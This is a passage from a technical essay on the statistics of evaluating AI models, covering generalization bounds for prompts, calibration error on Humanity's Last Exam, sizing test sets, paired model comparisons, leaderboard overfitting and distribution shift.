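- The images must be independent of the network. Thompson presents the result as a reason to train medical models on existing datasets, but if the same images train the network, z(x) depends on the sample and the proof no longer applies. Altered copies of an image, which Thompson suggests as a way to enlarge a dataset, are not independent draws either.

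### When some directions matter less

Thompson also gives a version for prompts that vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. It assumes that the embeddings lie in an ellipsoid, with p₁²/λ₁ + … + p_D²/λ_D ≤ 1, where pᵢ is now the i-th coordinate of an embedding and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix. These measure the spread in each direction. For N prompts, the term N·d·log(L/ε) becomes

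> N·(sum of log(L·√λᵢ/ε) over all directions with √λᵢ > ε/L).

Directions with a smaller spread are not counted because they cannot change the score noticeably. For example, if √λᵢ is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, only ten directions count at L = 100 and ε = 0.05. The leading term for 20 diseases then falls from 1.2 million to about 303,000.

However, a typical embedding lies far outside this ellipsoid. Each eigenvalue is the average squared deviation in its direction, so the sum of pᵢ²/λᵢ, with coordinates measured from the mean, averages D over the embeddings used to compute the matrix. With D = 512, stretching the ellipsoid by a factor of √512, or about 23, to reach a typical embedding raises the leading term to about 621,000.

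### What the bound covers in calibration

Hard bins violate the smoothness assumption at their boundaries. Thompson proposes replacing each boundary with a gradual transition, but this changes the quantity being measured. The forecaster who announces 50.1 percent before wet days and 49.9 percent before dry ones has a binned ECE of 0.499 with ten hard bins. If the boundary at 0.5 becomes a transition from 0.45 to 0.55, each forecast counts almost equally toward both bins, and the error falls to about 0.01. Narrowing the transition adds little to the sample size, which depends on L only through its logarithm, but for any width, some distribution puts all the forecasts inside the transition. Thompson's alternative is to analyze only forecasts away from the boundaries, which requires a limit on how many forecasts lie near them. With two diseases, hard bins need neither the transitions nor the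 limit. A forecast falls into a bin exactly when ⟨z(x), p₁ − p₂⟩ lies in some interval, so the counting argument for linear classifiers applies.

The proof applies to the smooth calibration error without changing its definition. Combining the cover above with the earlier bound for one predictor gives a bound of about 4.4 million images for the probabilities of one disease, four times the bound for the squared error.

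Thompson is also wrong about ECE. The paper describes ECE as "a coarse, binned approximation" to the mismatch that the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality controls, and adds that a small deviation in that inequality implies a small ECE, up to the bin width. If a forecaster announces 90 percent every day in a town where it rains on 10 percent of days, the distribution of forecasts in any sample matches the true distribution exactly, so the deviation is zero, but the ECE is 0.8. Applying the inequality to the outcomes doesn't help, because it shows only that the sample frequency of rain is close to 10 percent. The inequality limits the sampling error in a distribution function, which vanishes for every forecaster as the sample grows, but the gap between forecasts and outcomes need not vanish. The inequality is still useful for estimating that gap, as in the proof for cutoff calibration error.

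### Counting the prompts

A real prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of prompts of a given length is finite. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, so the logarithm of the number of ten-token prompts is about 108, whereas the cover above contributes 244 for each prompt embedding in 20 dimensions. For 20 diseases with ten tokens each, the union bound gives about 433,000 images for accuracy at ε = δ = 0.05. This requires no assumption about smoothness or effective dimension. The union bound also applies to hard bins, and the binned ECE of one disease's probability with 15 bins requires about 1.74 million images.

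The union bound does not have to treat all prompts alike. Before seeing the data, one can give each predictor h a weight P(h), with weights that sum to at most 1, and allow it a share P(h) of the failure probability δ. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

> true error ≤ sample error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)) for every h.

The allowed error now depends on the predictor, so no single sample size works for the whole class. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that bounds of this kind explain why large networks generalize. A trained network that compresses to a small file can receive a large weight, even if the class also contains networks that fit noise. Wilson cites an upper bound of 16.6 percent on a network's error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes.

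Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, list that figure as one that uses data to choose the weights, and give 58.2 percent for the version that does not. They applied weighted bounds to CLIP's prompts instead of to a network's parameters. A greedy search added whichever token most improved accuracy on the training images, and a language model, LLaMA-7B, supplied the weights, so natural-sounding prompts received more. Their bounds on the error rate, for the larger of two CLIP models, were:

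| Training data | Test error | Bound, equal weights | Bound, language-model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.028 | 0.128 | 0.063 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.180 | 0.471 | 0.266 |
| ImageNet, handwritten prompts | 0.256 | 0.448 | 0.319 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 images per class | 0.138 | 1.675 | 0.634 |

The first row agrees with the formula. Ten tokens for each of ten classes contribute about 1,081 to the numerator, so with 50,000 training images the bound allows a gap of about 0.104 between training and test error. On ImageNet, the best earlier bound for a whole network that did not use data to choose the weights was 0.930. With only 20 images per class, the equal-weight bound exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative. In that setting, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings was more accurate, with a test error of 0.038. Its bound was 2.591, however, so a small hypothesis class can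 have a better guarantee even when its predictor is less accurate.

The search also failed to fit noise. When Akinwande and colleagues randomized some of the training labels, training and test accuracy fell together. Their bounds assume that CLIP never saw the images used to choose the prompts, which nobody outside OpenAI can check because it has not released the training data. The bounds also assume, without explaining why, that the fixed network contains good classifiers for the task.

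In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried to obtain useful bounds from 150 to 300 examples for prompts that detect hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their search minimized the bound instead of the training error. When the language model that set the weights first read a short description of the task, the search chose "Is this hate speech?", which had an error bound of 0.468 at 90 percent confidence and a test error of 0.112. Without the description, the bound was 0.882. Testing one finished prompt on 150 fresh examples would give an upper limit only 0.09 above the measured error at the same confidence, so these bounds are more useful for explaining why prompts generalize than for certifying the error of a particular prompt.

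Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, consider a single prompt placed before every question to a language model. An answer counts as a success if the model gives the correct text at least a certain probability. For all prompts of up to ℓ tokens from a vocabulary of T, they bound the difference between the sample and true success rates by

> (√(8ℓ·ln(T+1)) + √(ln(1/δ)/2)) / √n.

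They describe this as, to their knowledge, the first generalization result for prompting, but Akinwande and colleagues had published one three years earlier. The bound is also looser than the plain union bound. For ten tokens and CLIP's vocabulary size, at ε = δ = 0.05, it requires about 375,000 examples, while the union bound requires about 22,400.

The lower bound is the newer contribution. If the prompt is long enough relative to the sample, there is a language model and a distribution for which some prompt does well on the sample and fails almost everywhere else. With a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens and a failure level of 5 percent, a prompt of 463 tokens is long enough for a sample of 1,000 examples. A guarantee that holds for every model therefore needs a sample size that grows in proportion to the prompt length. The proof uses a model built for the purpose, so ordinary language models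 may be much harder to overfit. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, the union bound requires about 2.2 million examples.

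## Sizing a real test set

Test sets for language models usually contain between a few dozen and a few thousand questions, far fewer than most bounds for whole classes require. An evaluator who has to work with an existing test set needs the formulas the other way round. Solving the accuracy bound for ε gives

> ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

for M models that someone chose before seeing the questions. The bound for binned ECE can be solved for ε in the same way. At δ = 0.05, three well-known test sets support these tolerances:

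| Test set | Questions | Accuracy, one model | Accuracy, 100 models | Binned ECE (15 bins), one model | Binned ECE (15 bins), 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.097 | 0.145 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, 2026). It has 198 questions and is the smallest of three nested sets; the larger two have 546 and 448 (*USA*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, dropped it from its index in September because models had saturated it. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers dozens of academic fields,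 in 2025. They have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions.

Several newer tests are much smaller. Artificial Analysis uses 40 physics questions from the benchmark CritPt v2, and with so few questions the tolerance for one model is 0.21. GPT-6 Astra scores 72 percent on them and GPT-6.1 Sol 69 percent. This gap is much smaller than the tolerance, so the scores do not show which model would do better on similar questions.

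The leading scores on the larger tests are also close. On HLE, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9 percent, a difference of 15 questions. On HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis reports 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 64 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 60 percent for Claude Fable 5.1.

The top model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard scores 54.80 percent, with a 95 percent interval of ±1.94 points. This is narrower than the ±2.7 points from Hoeffding's inequality because it matches the normal approximation 1.96·√(p(1−p)/n), which is accurate at this test set size. The 95 percent level applies to each interval separately, so on average nearly three of the leaderboard's 55 intervals miss the true value.

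### How Humanity's Last Exam measures calibration

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, ask each model to state a confidence between 0 and 100 percent along with its answer. They sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error,

> √( sum over bins k of (n_k/n)·(acc_k − conf_k)² ),

where n_k is the number of answers in bin k, acc_k is the share of them that are correct and conf_k is their average confidence. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the result is never smaller than the binned ECE for the same bins.

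The bins contain equal numbers of answers. Scale Labs uses code by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues with its default settings. *AugMix* (2019) describes bins of 100 predictions for the same measure, and 100 is also the default in pytorch-ood's port of the code (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*). At 100 answers per bin, 2,500 questions make 25 bins.

The accuracy in a bin of 100 answers has a standard error of up to five points. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the measured accuracy is within 14 points of its true value for one bin, and within 19 points for all 25 bins at once. The combined calibration error varies less. By a normal approximation, it is within about six points of its noise-free value for the same bins in 95 percent of test sets. Because of noise, a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidences would score about four points instead of zero.

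The differences on the leaderboard are often much larger than that. The models in second and third place have accuracies of 46.50 and 46.44 percent but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. The top model's calibration error is 39 points. When the exam first appeared, the models Scale Labs tested had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracies below 10 percent.

The port appears to have a bug. Its loop stops one bin early, so the most confident answers are left out of the sum but still count toward n. If the exam's own code has the same loop, it omits the 100 most confident answers from the sum. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence that it does. The paper replaced each model's confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100. For OpenAI's o1, which was right 8.0 percent of the time, this should give an error of about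 51 points over all bins, but the measured error was 45. The errors for three other models were also four to five points too low.

The effect is larger on small test sets. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, applies the released code to 398 problems with a bin size of 40. The port would add the remainder to the last bin, bringing it to 78 answers, and then skip that bin, which is a fifth of the data. A gap of 50 points in every bin would appear as 45.

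Han and colleagues used random confidences as a baseline, which had a calibration error of 36 points. OpenAI's o3 had an error of 34 points, so its stated confidences were hardly more informative than random ones. Its error was lower than o1's mainly because its confidences were spread out, while o1 was nearly always confident and usually wrong. A model can also get a perfect calibration score by giving only wrong answers with 0 percent confidence, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out.

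The prompt also affects calibration error. When Han and colleagues asked models to explain their confidence on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, o3's error fell from 24 to 9 points. No sample size would make the two figures agree, because they come from different predictors.

With fewer questions and smaller errors, the number of bins can determine whether two methods appear to differ. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with a probe that reads confidence from a model's internal state, on the same 842 questions. With 15 bins, the ECE is 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.050 for the probe, but with ten bins it is 0.033 and 0.034. A perfectly calibrated predictor with evenly spread outputs would have an average ECE on 842 questions of about 0.041 with 15 bins and 0.034 with ten, so the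 data do not show that either signal is miscalibrated.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and correctness, so it needs no bins. Because it averages per-case scores, 2,500 questions support a tolerance of 0.027, the same as for accuracy. However, calibration error is only one part of the Brier score, as the earlier decomposition of squared loss shows. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score.

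### When the worst-case formula is too pessimistic

Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for a true accuracy of 50 percent, where scores vary most. The variance σ² = p(1−p) is 0.25 at that point but only 0.029 for a model that is right 97 percent of the time. Bernstein's inequality takes this into account:

> Pr(|acc_S(f) − acc_D(f)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−nε² / (2σ² + 2ε/3)).

For a tolerance of one percentage point at 95 percent confidence, Bernstein's inequality requires 2,393 questions at an accuracy of 97 percent, while Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445. Bernstein's inequality doesn't reduce the number of questions needed on HLE, where the best models' accuracy is close to 50 percent.

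The evaluator does not know σ² in advance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the sample variance V. For scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1−δ,

> true average ≤ sample average + √(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n−1)).

The last term is 4.4 points for 198 questions, which is too large for a small test set. For yes/no scores, exact binomial probabilities work better. Suppose a model answers all 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly. If its true error rate were above 1.5 percent, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score, so the evaluator can state an upper limit of 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives a limit of 8.7 percent.

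Comparing two models on the same questions can also need far less data than the separate tolerances suggest. Questions that both models answer correctly, or both answer incorrectly, do not affect the difference between their scores. Let D be the share of questions that exactly one model answers correctly, Δ the difference in accuracy, and n the number of questions. The standard error of the difference is about √((D − Δ²)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired calculation for language models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Wang found in 2025 that it can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

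Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by four points on the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond. If the two models' errors were independent, exactly one model would be right on about 450 questions, with Claude right on 245 of them and GPT-6 Astra on 205. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least that uneven about 7 percent of the time. If exactly one model were right on only 200 questions, the split would be 120 to 80, and that chance would be about 0.6 percent. The published scores are the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs each model's results on each question to tell which case holds. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation to more than two models.

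The number of questions is a poor guide to how well a test separates the best models. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) fitted a standard statistical model of test-taking to the answers of 29 language models. The questions measured models of moderate ability most precisely, and precision dropped sharply for the strongest ones.

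### Choosing models after seeing the scores

Developers often look at a score, change the model and test again. The union bound does not cover a model that depends on earlier scores.

On a test with 2,500 yes/no questions, someone submits 1,000 sheets of random answers, sees each score, and reverses every sheet that scored below half. They then make a final sheet from the majority answer to each question. It scores about 69 percent, but its true accuracy on new questions is 50 percent. This 19-point error exceeds the 4.6-point tolerance for 1,000 fixed sheets. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine learning competitions, describes this attack.

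*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a defence against overfitting to a reused test set. The analyst has a training set but can use the test set, or holdout, only through an algorithm that compares each model's training score with its holdout score. If the scores differ by less than a threshold (with some random noise added), the algorithm returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise it returns the holdout score plus noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. No single holdout case has much influence on the answers, so the analyst cannot learn the quirks of the sample. The required holdout size grows with the logarithm of the number of queries and roughly with the square root of the budget.

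"The reusable holdout" (Dwork et al., 2015) simulated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 attributes unrelated to the outcome. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the outcome in the same direction on both sets. With 500 attributes, the classifier was about 63 percent accurate on an ordinary holdout, though its true accuracy was 50 percent. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50 percent.

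Three studies in 2019 looked for this kind of overfitting in practice and found little.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Sampling error cannot explain this, since 10,000 new ImageNet images are enough to estimate the accuracy of 100 models at once to within about two points. The models kept nearly the same order, and gains on the old test set came with larger gains on the new one, whereas the newest models should have lost the most if developers had been fitting their models to the old test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*,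 traced most of the ImageNet drop to noise in the human judgments used to match the new images to the old. After they corrected for this noise, 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Participants see their scores on a public test set throughout a competition, and their scores on a private set, used only once, decide the winner. The two scores were usually close.

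Mania, Miller and colleagues offered an explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. Two models that are each 75 percent accurate and make independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on 62.5 percent of images. Real ImageNet models are both right or both wrong much more often. Testing many similar models therefore requires a smaller test set than the union bound implies, for the same reason that chaining improves on that bound.

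These studies concern image classifiers and competitions with hidden answers, and language models raise further problems. A public benchmark's questions can enter the training data, which makes the model depend on the test set. Developers can also test many versions and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on the ranking site Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models had independent errors, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. At an accuracy near 50 percent, that is about two percentage points on HLE and seven on GPQA Diamond.

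Benchmark makers have responded by keeping questions private. Sixty percent of the Artificial Analysis index now comes from tests with private questions or answers. Scale Labs also keeps a private set of HLE questions to check for overfitting, but does not currently publish scores on it.

### Questions that come in clusters

All the formulas treat questions as independent draws. Many test sets instead contain several questions about one passage, or several attempts at one task. If each group has m scores and any two scores in a group have correlation ρ, the sample is worth only

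> n / (1 + (m−1)·ρ)

independent scores. For example, Artificial Analysis runs GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, five times on each of its 100 tasks. The 500 attempts are worth 500 independent ones if ρ = 0, 167 if ρ = 0.5 and 100 if ρ = 1. Repeated attempts reduce the noise in a model's answers, but they add no new tasks.

Miller gives a formula that does not assume a common correlation. It starts with the usual variance and adds the product (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) for every pair of scores in the same group, where s̄ is the average score. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, cites Miller's finding that the corrected standard error can be more than three times the simple one. If it is exactly three times as large, 2,500 questions give the same precision as about 278 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*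 cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. The effective sample size is then 36 to 16 percent of the apparent one, or 900 to 400 questions instead of 2,500.

### The population behind the questions

A larger sample brings the estimate closer to the accuracy on the distribution D that produced the questions. If users' questions follow another distribution D′, the error can be as large as

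> ε + TV(D, D′),

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. More data shrink only ε.

According to Scale Labs, contributors submitted over 70,000 questions to HLE, and only the 13,000 or so that several leading models answered incorrectly went on to human review. This filter biases the scores of those models downward, because it removed most questions they could answer.

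A model can be overconfident on one distribution and underconfident on another. Han and colleagues found that o3 stated an average confidence of 55 percent on HLE but was right only 20 percent of the time. On the easy GSM8k problems, its average confidence was 84 percent and its accuracy was 97 percent.

Wrong answer keys cause a similar error. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that about 30 percent of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checks and revises the questions, and reports that such flaws bias both accuracy and calibration. The Center for AI Safety maintains HLE-Rolling, a version it updates with corrections and harder questions. Each update changes D, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

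If an evaluator knows how the two populations differ, reweighting can help. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 78 percent on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond and 58 percent on the knowledge half. For a user whose questions are 90 percent reasoning, its estimated accuracy is 76 percent instead of 68. GPT-6 Astra scores 78 and 50 percent, so its reweighted estimate is about 75 percent, and its deficit shrinks from four points to less than one. The reweighted estimates rely mostly on 500 of the questions, so the sample is equivalent to about 610 equally weighted questions and the tolerance rises from 4.3 to 5.5 points. Reweighting also assumes that the user's reasoning questions resemble the exam's, and it cannot estimate accuracy on work that the test set leaves out, such as open-ended research.
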